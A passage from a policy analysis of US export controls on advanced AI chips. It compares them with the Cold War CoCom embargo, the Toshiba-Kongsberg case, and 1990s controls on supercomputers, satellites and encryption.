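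Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Commerce Department announced two days before the deadline that it would drop the rule. Kharon reported that BIS argued the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Gayed argues that the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. BIS never enforced the rule, so any such effect came from governments anticipating it.

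The extra settings gave officials finer control over where chips went, but they offended more governments than a simpler rule would have. That made it harder to keep good relations with the countries in the middle tier, a goal outside the original three.

Replacing the old rule took a long time. BIS sent a new version to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The old rule had not been repealed, and companies were unsure which parts applied. In May 2026 BIS had to clarify that an earlier requirement covering Chinese companies' foreign offices and data centres had remained in force throughout, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

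The November 2026 rule keeps part of the old design on a smaller scale. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the shipments, so American ownership now partly replaces vetting.

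The same rule also covers rented computing power, which earlier licences did not. Since 2009 BIS had taken the position that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it couldn't legally import. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, the equivalent of about 750 H200s. This is a new instrument for limiting China's compute, because it can reduce the amount that Chinese companies rent even if the number of chips shipped to China stays the same.

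### One agency and one decision

The argument for counting the licence as a single instrument is that BIS makes one decision on each application, to approve it or not, whatever the clauses contain. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story from April 2026, cites several people who said that Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. His predecessors rarely intervened in individual cases. When chip companies complained about delays, he reportedly told them to call him. If one official can block any sale for any reason, the separate conditions matter less than his overall view of the sale.

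The argument is weaker than it first seems, because officials decide on each shipment separately. By approving safe buyers and refusing risky ones, they can change who gets the chips without changing the total, as they could with country allocations. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents this as the purpose of the January rule, which lets officials assess the risk of each transaction without banning lower-risk sales.

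The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not always act alone. It announced in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule. But other departments' views do not always prevail. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite security concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

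Officials can also leave an application undecided. BIS denied only 2% of the 37,943 applications it handled in fiscal 2023, according to Marine Link, but a company that waits a year for an answer may lose the sale anyway.

Sources disagree on how common such waits are. BIS reports that it processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 in an average of 62 days, within the 90-day statutory benchmark and despite a 43-day government shutdown. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council and found that 66% had applications pending for at least three months, and 31% for one to two years. These figures can both be right, because the official average excludes applications still pending. The survey was also small, and companies with stuck applications had the most reason to answer it.

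The average rose from 38 days in 2023 to 60 in 2024, so most of the increase to 62 days came before the agency's current leaders took office. Senator Warren blamed those leaders in a July 2026 letter that compared the 62-day average with the 2023 figure (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Chip companies may have waited longer than average. TTNews cites industry data showing that licences to sell chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took 76 days in the first half of 2025.

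BIS has also lost many of the people who do this work. It shrank by 101 people, or 19%, between 2024 and April 2026, according to TTNews. Nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in the unit that handles licences and writes rules had left, including at least 15 licensing officers. A person familiar with the agency told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled, and denied that closer control from the top had caused a backlog. The agency's planning problems predate the current administration. The GAO found that BIS had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025).

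A shortage of staff can turn two independent instruments, buyer screening and a volume cap, into one. Suppose licensing officers have 10,000 hours a year and spend 10 hours on each application, so they can decide 1,000. If officials demand more thorough checks on buyers and each application then takes 20 hours, the same staff can decide only 500. Officials meant the stricter checks to change who gets the chips, but the checks also halve the number of sales they can approve. With twice the staff, they could screen buyers more carefully and still approve as many sales as before.

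Missing information also limits how well the license conditions can work. BIS depends on the exporter for evidence about American orders and on the Chinese buyer for a description of its own security. To check the foundry certification, BIS would have to know what TSMC would have made without the Chinese order. The rule lets BIS check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but it still needs staff to do so.

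Buyer screening also depends on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. Warren's letter pointed out that BIS had added no organisations to it since October 2025, compared with 465 in 2023. It also cited reports that officials had flagged more than 100 companies as security risks but BIS had declined to add them. If the list is out of date, an exporter can comply with the screening condition and still sell to a company officials consider dangerous.

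The administration wants a much larger BIS, mostly for enforcement. The agency's budget for fiscal 2026 is $235 million (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). For 2027 it has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*). Kessler (2026) told Congress that the enforcement unit had more cases than it could handle, and that the request would raise its budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. The unit that handles licences would get a smaller increase. More investigators would make it riskier for exporters to submit false certifications but would do little to shorten the queue for licences.

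## What counts as an effective control, and the Cold War embargo

People who disagree about whether chip controls work are often measuring different things. A control can affect a rival in at least four ways:

- Denial: the rival doesn't get the product, or gets too little of it to matter.
- Delay: the rival gets the product, or an equivalent, later than it otherwise would have.
- Raised cost: the rival gets it but pays more, in money, electricity or engineers' time.
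- Preserved lead: the rival stays further behind than it would have without the control.

American officials have aimed at more than one of these. Their aim was denial in October 2022, when they introduced the chip controls to cut China off from high-end chips and stop it from making its own, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. The January 2026 rule allows H200 sales but is meant to keep China from overtaking the United States, so its aim is to preserve a lead. Large H200 shipments would be a failure by the 2022 standard but might be a success by the 2026 one.

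All four effects depend on a comparison with what would have happened without the control, which nobody can observe. Suppose, with invented dates, that American forces start using a new technology in 2026. The rival would have had it in 2030, but controls delay it until 2033. The delay is three years, and the lead grows from four years to seven. An outsider sees only the seven-year gap and can't tell how much of it the controls caused. If lost export income also slows American research, so that American forces don't get the technology until 2027, the delay is still three years but the lead is only six.

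In 1958 the American economist Thomas Schelling described the purpose of export controls in a way that doubles as a test. As Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, quotes him, they are meant "to reduce the military strength of another country sufficiently to warrant any costs". Schelling included among the costs any military strength that the country imposing the control loses itself. A control passes if

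value of the rival's lost military strength > economic cost at home + value of military strength lost at home

Even a control that delays a rival for years can fail this test if the delay has little military effect or the lost sales weaken companies that the American military relies on. A cheap control can pass even if it makes the rival's weapons only slightly more expensive.

The only goal in Schelling's test is relative military strength, and lost exports count as a cost of pursuing it. Chip controls that slow AI at a Chinese online retailer pass the test only if the slowdown eventually affects the Chinese armed forces.

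### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. In 1949 Congress also passed the Export Control Act, which allowed controls for national security, foreign policy and short supply, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2023), so American licensing has had several purposes from the beginning. After China entered the Korean War, the allies applied stricter rules to it through a sister committee, ChinCom, which they merged into CoCom in 1957.

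CoCom met in Paris and had no founding treaty. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes its three lists, which covered nuclear items, munitions, and industrial goods with military uses. The industrial list included goods that the Soviet bloc lacked and was unlikely to learn to make soon. This criterion was sensible because withholding something a rival can make for itself achieves little.

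CoCom could restrict a product only if every member agreed. A government that wanted to sell a listed item could request an exception, which also required unanimous consent. The importer's government issued a certificate promising that the goods would arrive and would not go on to a third country without permission. Each country's customs service and police enforced the rules, and CoCom had no way to punish a member that ignored them. It had a staff of about a dozen and an annual budget of roughly $500,000.

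The system worked better when the allies needed American money. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023) explains that in the early years they depended on Marshall Plan aid, and American preferences largely determined the lists. A 1951 law also denied American aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the bloc. By the 1980s Western Europe and Japan had leading manufacturers of their own, wanted shorter lists, and suspected Washington of defining products to restrict their exports but not those of American competitors.

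A 1976 dispute shows how the rules could fail. Cyril Bath, an American toolmaker, wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused because the presses might help the Soviet aircraft industry, then changed its mind because similar ones were available from France, and asked CoCom for an exception. Investigators found that French companies had exported their presses without asking CoCom, but France never admitted it, so CoCom turned the American request down. The Soviet Union still got its presses and Cyril Bath lost the sale, so by Schelling's test the control had a cost and no benefit.

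### Did the embargo work?

CoCom did not keep Western technology from the Soviet Union. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025, Texas National Security Review) reports that the KGB set up a directorate to acquire it in 1963 and had about a thousand agents doing so by the early 1980s. In 1981 a KGB officer codenamed Farewell gave the West internal records of the effort. A National Academies panel studied the evidence in 1987. Its findings, in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, include Soviet claims to have fully met more than 3,500 requests from industry between 1976 and 1980. About 70% of the items were under Western export controls.

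The panel warned that Soviet officials may have exaggerated their successes to impress their superiors. It also judged espionage the most valuable channel for the Soviet military, and export controls do little to stop spies. Smugglers used front companies, and one West German dealer reportedly had more than 75. Other technology arrived legally, as CoCom granted thousands of exceptions each year during the détente of the 1970s. In one case, the Nixon administration approved a sale of American machines for grinding ball bearings that probably improved Soviet missile guidance.

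The embargo made technology more expensive for the Soviet Union, which employed tens of thousands of people to collect it and could draw on a fund of about half a billion roubles. But by Soviet estimates, the two ministries that gained most saved the equivalent of $800 million in research costs between 1976 and 1980, so the effort was probably worthwhile. Merton considers Soviet lobbying against the controls the best indirect evidence that they worked. The lobbying suggests that Soviet leaders found the controls a nuisance, but it doesn't show how much of one.

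Some assessments from the time support the view that CoCom caused delay. The economist Philip Hanson concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development, as Lind and Mastanduno report. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. In 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits, which implies that well-enforced controls would have made some difference.

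Estimates of the gap itself varied widely:

| Estimate | What it covers | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2 to 5 years |
| Defense Department, for the mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10 to 12 years |
| Defense Department, for the mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4 to 6 years |
| CIA, 1986 | Semiconductor industry | 8 to 9 years |
| National Academies panel, 1987 | Most civilian technology with military uses | 5 to 10 years |

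The CIA's figure for the mid-1980s is three or four years higher than the Defense Department's. Because their estimates of the gap differed by that much, nobody could confidently say that CoCom accounted for two years of it.

The Defense Department and the panel also disagreed about the trend. The department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had halved the American lead in microelectronics, while the panel thought the Soviets were not closing the gap in most civilian technology. Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure. The Soviet armed forces got the best equipment and scientists first, so many of their weapons were as modern as Western ones even though civilian industry lagged. In 1988 the Pentagon warned that the Soviets were rapidly closing the gap in weapons quality, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*. Schelling's test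 is about military strength, so a lead in civilian technology matters less than the table might suggest.

Most analysts attributed the Soviet lag mainly to the Soviet economy. According to Merton, the CIA's 1986 report called export controls only "possibly" a factor and gave more weight to poor production and management. Factory managers had quotas to meet, and installing a new process could make them miss one. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that 85% of design offices were still copying drawings by hand. The National Academies panel suspected that copying Western products had kept Soviet industry behind, because the originals were out of date by the time engineers had reproduced them. If so, stricter controls might have helped Soviet industry in some fields.

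No one knows whether CoCom as a whole passed Schelling's test. The Defense Department commissioned a study of how much research spending the Soviets had saved and how much the West had spent in response, but the panel found the study's methods and conclusions unconvincing. Applying the test would also have required a comparable estimate of the harm CoCom did to American companies and alliances.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

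The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules began with John Walker's spy ring, which sold US Navy secrets to the Soviet Union for nearly twenty years. Soviet officials learned from these secrets that the Americans could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise, according to Wrubel, and looked in the West for machine tools that could make quieter propellers.

In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company in which Toshiba held just over half the shares. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes two deals. The first, in April 1981, was for four milling machines for a total of $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls and software. The second, in April 1983, was for four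 more machines at $10.7 million.

The machines were valuable because they could move along many axes at once, nine in the first batch and five in the second. A propeller blade curves in several directions, and a machine that follows the curve in one continuous movement leaves a smoother surface, which makes less noise in the water. CoCom banned sales to the bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had two, and listed them under the name of a permitted model. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controls were for the less capable machine. Once the equipment reached Leningrad, Kongsberg employees restored its full capability, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

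Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines, as Lind and Mastanduno recount. Lax enforcement in one country thus encouraged a company in another to break the rules. Later investigations found that Kongsberg had been working with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s to sell potentially dangerous equipment to the Soviets.

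American intelligence agencies learned of the sales in 1986, according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an officer's personal account. Japan denied the allegations until the middle of 1987. On 1 July that year, nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Reagan administration opposed sanctions and argued that working with allies to improve CoCom would be better, but Congress imposed them in August 1988. It had to soften them because the American military used the companies' products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles. The same law let the government punish foreign companies for future violations. Bown points out that severe penalties for selling a product give allies less reason to agree to restrict it.

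Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. It also changed its law so that officials could restrict exports for security as well as economic reasons, according to the National Academies. The criminal penalty was much lighter, a fine of $15,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that a Tokyo court convicted the company only over parts and software it had supplied later, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the machine sales had run out.

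Critics alleged that the sale had made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter and done between $1 billion and $100 billion of damage to the US Navy. Even the lowest figure is about 35 times what Toshiba Machine charged for all eight machines. If that figure is right, a control that had stopped the sale would easily have passed Schelling's test.

But there are good reasons to doubt these figures. A $30 billion estimate rested mainly on the assumption that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet, which Merton calls hyperbolic. Defense officials had an interest in a high number, and the CIA officer recalls that many of them used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines. The Soviet navy also began to receive the much quieter Victor III submarines in the late 1970s, before the first Toshiba machines were in place in 1983. The National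 Interest's *Russia's Victor III* credits Walker's spying for the reduction in noise. The machines could still have helped with later submarines, but the extra benefit may have been modest if Soviet shipyards already had similar French machines.

The case does show why a small sale can matter. The National Academies panel thought that losing a few units of most products would make little military difference, but it made an exception for "keystone" equipment, which a country can use to produce other hardware in quantity. Eight propeller-milling machines are a plausible example, as is a machine for printing chips. Eight AI chips would not qualify, because a buyer needs thousands to train a large model.

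### Lessons for controls on China

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom: control lists grow, technology gets through, and allies quarrel. They expect all three problems to be worse with China.

Control lists grew partly because almost any advanced industry can help an army. In 1976 an influential Defense Department study, the Bucy report, recommended controlling the know-how behind products as well as the products, and the department's list of critical technologies eventually ran to 800 pages. Members of Congress added political pressure by blaming the export rules when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979 in trucks from a factory with Western equipment. By 1988 the American control list had 214 categories, of which only 124 matched CoCom's. Longer lists are harder to enforce and give allies more to object to. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, hoped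 to avoid this with a "small yard" of restricted technologies behind a "high fence".

The record is mixed. By Lind and Mastanduno's own account, CoCom settled on a narrow list in the 1960s and enforced it reasonably well, but in the 1970s governments granted many exceptions. The rules seem to have tightened and loosened with the level of alarm about the Soviet Union. Since the article appeared in 2025, American chip controls have also loosened in some respects and tightened in others.

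The worst quarrel with allies came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, and applied them to European companies supplying a Soviet pipeline. Margaret Thatcher complained that Britain was losing jobs because of the policy. European governments told their companies to carry out their contracts, and the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. Under Schelling's test, this episode counts as a harm with very little benefit to offset it.

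Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology than Soviet ones were. They learned from foreign partners in solar power and batteries and now dominate both industries. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that controls will do less to hold China back, because its companies can adapt and find substitutes. But the same skill makes each leak more harmful. A Soviet factory might have left an imported machine idle, whereas a Chinese AI company will use an imported chip at once. So an effective control would deny China more than CoCom denied the Soviet Union, even if it is harder to sustain.

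The costs are also higher than they were during the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than about 10% of the CoCom countries' total trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which supply the chip industry. It has already retaliated against American controls by restricting exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium.

Optimists put more weight on how few companies supply the key technology. A government that controls a point in a network that others can't avoid can use it to cut them off, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call "weaponized interdependence." The Soviet Union could buy milling machines from several countries, but ASML is the world's only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing (lithography) machines, so no competitor can undercut it as the French undercut Toshiba Machine.

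Bown (2020) argues in *Export Controls* that controls can protect security only if other governments with comparable technology restrict it too. When fewer countries supply a technology, fewer governments have to cooperate. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier country has a 90% chance of enforcing a ban properly, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is about 21% with fifteen countries (0.9¹⁵) and about 73% with three. The Toshiba case suggests that CoCom's actual odds were worse, since a breach in one country made breaches elsewhere more likely. According to War on the Rocks, the Netherlands and Japan had both adopted controls on chip technology by early 2023, though without naming China.

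This argument is stronger for the machines than for the chips. A lithography machine is hard to hide and needs its maker for maintenance and software updates. An AI chip fits in a shoebox, and once Nvidia has sold millions of them around the world, having a single supplier doesn't make them much easier to control. Defenders of the chip controls therefore tend to argue that the controls raise China's costs, rather than that they keep the chips out. One defender, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, argues that the controls impose a large extra cost on Chinese AI even at the present level of smuggling, and that technology to verify a chip's location could almost eliminate smuggling.

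Lind and Mastanduno reply that even a narrow chokepoint works best before the target has had time to adapt. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could not buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it bought more of the older kind while it still could. By 2025 it was using them to make chips only a generation or so behind Taiwan's best, though a much smaller share of its chips worked. In this case, the control on machines had raised China's costs and probably delayed it somewhat, but had not denied it advanced chips.

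## Earlier controls that also had to protect sales

For much of the Cold War, American officials accepted lost exports as a consequence of an embargo. The historians Mario Daniels and John Krige say this changed in the 1980s, according to a review in Phenomenal World of their 2022 book, *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*. Competition from Japan persuaded Washington that market share in goods such as memory chips was a source of military strength, because profits from civilian sales paid for research that the armed forces could use. The reviewer thinks the change was less clear-cut. The Truman administration also wanted to use the 1949 Export Control Act to fight inflation, and the dispute that nearly defeated the bill was about edible oils.

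By the 1990s, the government was openly using the same controls to deny technology to rivals and to keep exporters competitive. It tried this with fast computers, commercial satellites and encryption software, with quite different results for each.

### High-performance computers

Governments use high-performance computers to forecast the weather, design aircraft and simulate nuclear explosions. In the 1990s the United States rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), much as it now rates AI chips by TPP, and required a licence to export those above a threshold. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how often the threshold changed. From 1996 the threshold varied by country, and the later figures here are for China, Russia, India and others in the same tier.

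| Date of change | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The performance limit above which a computer needed a licence for sale to a civilian buyer in China rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, doubling about every 15 months. It rose this quickly because ordinary computers were getting faster. The 2002 limit matched the rating of a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rules many of them would have needed a licence for sale to any Chinese buyer.

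The 1996 thresholds drew heavily on *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) compared the performance that the government could no longer control with the performance that important military work required. A sensible threshold had to fall between the two. The researchers put the limit of control at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. Many American national security applications ran at about 7,000, or at 10,000 and above.

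That gap was bound to close. If available computers double in speed every d months, a machine with speed P catches up with a line at L after

d × log₂(L/P) months

If the uncontrollable level doubled every 18 months, it would rise from 7,000 to 10,000 MTOPS in about nine months. The computing power that military applications need would not rise with it. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a computer of 958 MTOPS, and a rival with the right software and data could do similar work on the same sort of machine. Each increase in the threshold therefore let ordinary trade continue but gave up control over more military uses.

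The team's 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, said the controls could work only if important security problems required these computers, countries of concern had the skill to pursue such problems, and the machines had features that made control possible.

Whether the last condition held depended on what "uncontrollable" meant. American law already had a related concept, foreign availability, which applies when controlled countries can buy a product of comparable quality from outside the United States, without restriction and in large enough quantities to defeat the control's purpose. By this test, GAO found in 1998 that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to China or Russia. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated foreign sales, and Japan, Germany and Britain had their own controls. China's best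 confirmed machines ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and used American technology.

The Stanford team worried instead about the leakage of American computers. It argued that a computer model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it goes on open sale, when the first owners replace their machines and the maker loses track of the old ones. Agreements with Japan and Germany can't prevent that. GAO objected that the study had assumed this leakage without measuring it, and had never estimated the cost of stopping it. The study was also vague about when machines might become hard to track, putting the point at 200 sold or at several thousand.

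The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept. But its own annual report that year had called "setting control levels above foreign availability" the key to effective controls. GAO had the stronger argument about evidence, though the study was right that the problem would get worse.

The government had also loosened the controls without assessing how rivals would use the computers. The Stanford team was supposed to find out but said the data did not exist. The Energy Department completed an assessment two and a half years after the change and concluded that China's nuclear programme had the most to gain, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. GAO kept finding similar gaps. In 1999 it judged that the president's case for new thresholds did not fully meet the legal requirements, and in 2002 it called for "more thorough analysis" of the jump to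 190,000.

The number of licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. Over 21 months, American companies sent 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million after its machines reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A Sun computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute. In response, Congress required exporters to give notice of sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and required officials to inspect every such computer after delivery. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was there but not what it was calculating. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700 inspections.

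Evidence of much commercial damage is hard to find. *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that vendors in China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan gained market share while the rules constrained American ones, but it gives no figures. China was also a minor customer. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, it bought $780 million of American computers and components in 2004, about 3% of US exports of these goods, and licence applications for computer sales to China that year totalled only $35 million.

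Clustering, in which users link many ordinary computers to work on one problem, also undermined the threshold, because a buyer who couldn't get one fast machine could combine several permitted ones. Between 2000 and 2001 GAO, CSIS and the Defense Science Board all recommended abandoning MTOPS. President Clinton supported ending the controls altogether, but the 1998 defence act required them, and in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's provisions. The government switched to a new measure of speed in 2006.

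### Commercial satellites

The United States tightened satellite controls as it was loosening computer controls. From 1976 it usually treated commercial satellites as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. In 1996 it moved them to the Commerce Department's more flexible list of civilian goods with military uses.

That year a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by Loral, an American company, failed at launch. A rocket with a Hughes satellite had failed the year before. Hoffner (2020) recounts in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that insurance brokers wanted an explanation before covering more launches, so the Chinese operator invited engineers from several companies, including Loral and Hughes, to review the failure. No American official took part. The United States later fined both companies heavily, because advice on fixing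 a space rocket can also improve a ballistic missile. Some members of Congress blamed the looser satellite rules, and a law passed in 1998 put satellites back under ITAR in 1999.

ITAR applied to parts as well as whole satellites, even after they left the United States. A European company that used a single American component needed the US government's permission to re-export the finished satellite.

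The American share of satellite manufacturing revenue then fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). CNAS puts the share before the change higher, at about 75%, and Time's *China's Takeoff in the Space Industry* reports American manufacturers' figure of 80%. In the 2007 study, companies reported that ITAR had cost them an average of $588 million a year in foreign sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) put losses from export controls at $988 million to $2 billion over 2009–12, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. Both estimates came from companies that wanted looser rules.

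Hoffner disputes that ITAR caused the fall in market share. The share had begun to recover by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. (CNAS puts it below half in 2012, which is difficult to reconcile with this recovery.) The industry also records revenue in the year of launch, at least three years after a typical order. Much of the revenue from 1996–98 therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, under ITAR. If so, the usual comparison is largely between two periods with the same rules.

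There were other causes too. The satellite operator Iridium went bankrupt in 1999. The American telecommunications industry then lost half a million jobs in two years during the crash of the early 2000s. Globalstar went bankrupt in 2002, and Teledesic cancelled a large constellation. European governments also had their own reasons to support a space industry, including jobs and an independent navigation system.

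The most famous evidence against ITAR was a line of French satellites that Alcatel Space began marketing in 2002 as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no American parts. They were aimed mainly at customers who wanted to launch on Chinese rockets because of the lower price. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*, China's bid to launch one such satellite may have been as much as 40% below Western competitors' bids. But the State Department later discovered that the most profitable model had contained American parts all along, because suppliers had neglected to get licences. By 2013 Alcatel's successor had dropped the line.

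Hoffner's argument is less convincing for companies that make parts. In the Bureau of Industry and Security survey, 257 organisations said that export controls had encouraged foreign customers to design out or avoid American products, and 128 said the controls had helped create foreign competitors. One described itself as "the supplier of last choice". A small supplier could lose its European customers without affecting America's share of finished satellites. ITAR probably did lasting harm to some of these suppliers, while the crash and foreign investment explain much of the fall in satellite revenue.

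Congress asked for an assessment of the risks of moving satellites off the munitions list. The Defense and State Departments' *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that most communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites were no longer critical to national security. No other space-faring country controlled all commercial satellites as munitions. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 close partners and approved 95.7% of them without conditions. About six were denied or sent back for lack of information.

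The departments recognized that a country new to space could use these satellites for basic military communications, imaging or jamming. But it could buy similar satellites elsewhere, and the US government would then know less about what it was acquiring. Strict American rules therefore hurt exporters while doing little to keep such satellites from other countries.

In November 2014, after Congress agreed to the change, most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control, while military satellites and the most capable imaging satellites stayed under ITAR. The departments' plan let close partners buy many items without a licence, and let foreign companies re-export a satellite if controlled American parts made up less than 25% of its value. But for China and other embargoed countries, it kept a presumption of denial and removed the 25% allowance, so even one specially designed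 American connector in a European satellite would require a licence for export to China.

The restrictions seem to have limited China's sales more than its technical progress. De Selding writes in *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant* that they failed completely to slow China's rocket development, because China had plenty of its own satellites to launch, but did stunt its growth as a launch exporter. *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, is more favourable, finding that satellite controls hindered rivals for a time, partly because the supply chain was concentrated in a few places, but became much less effective as the technology spread.

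Neither account gives the length of the delay. China launched its first BeiDou navigation satellite in 2000, only a year after the rules tightened. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) puts China ahead in navigation and Earth-observation satellites but behind in reusable rockets and large internet constellations.

### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but from 1992 it readily allowed exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. The limit helped American intelligence agencies read foreign communications, but software companies wanted to sell one secure product everywhere.

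Faster computers made the limit on key length outdated, as they had the MTOPS threshold. In 1995 a French researcher using idle computers took eight days to break a message protected by the 40-bit key in the export version of Netscape's browser. A 56-bit key, the length in the US government's own standard, takes about 65,000 times as much work to find. Even so, in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in less than three days.

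In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. It recommended gradually relaxing the export controls on encryption without abolishing them, and making 56-bit products easy to export. The council's committee accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. But they had also made it scarcer at home, because many companies did not want to maintain a strong American version and a weak foreign one. The controls were therefore leaving American businesses less protected as well as reducing their sales. The committee thought the affected market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, but admitted that the cost was hard to estimate.

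At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for authorities to obtain a user's key. Foreign customers had little reason to want this feature. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Exporters blamed the controls for this competition, although the count doesn't measure how good the products were or how many would have existed without the controls.

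In January 2000 the administration allowed companies to export retail encryption of any key length to most countries after a one-time review. Sales to embargoed countries remained restricted. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old, weak export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

### Comparison with AI chips

The government largely stopped trying to deny foreign buyers computers and encryption, though for computers it did so one threshold at a time. For satellites, it gave up sales in 1999, then in 2014 set different rules for different products and destinations. In Tinbergen's terms, this added an independent instrument. Selling a satellite part to France brought in about as much money as selling it to China, with much less risk.

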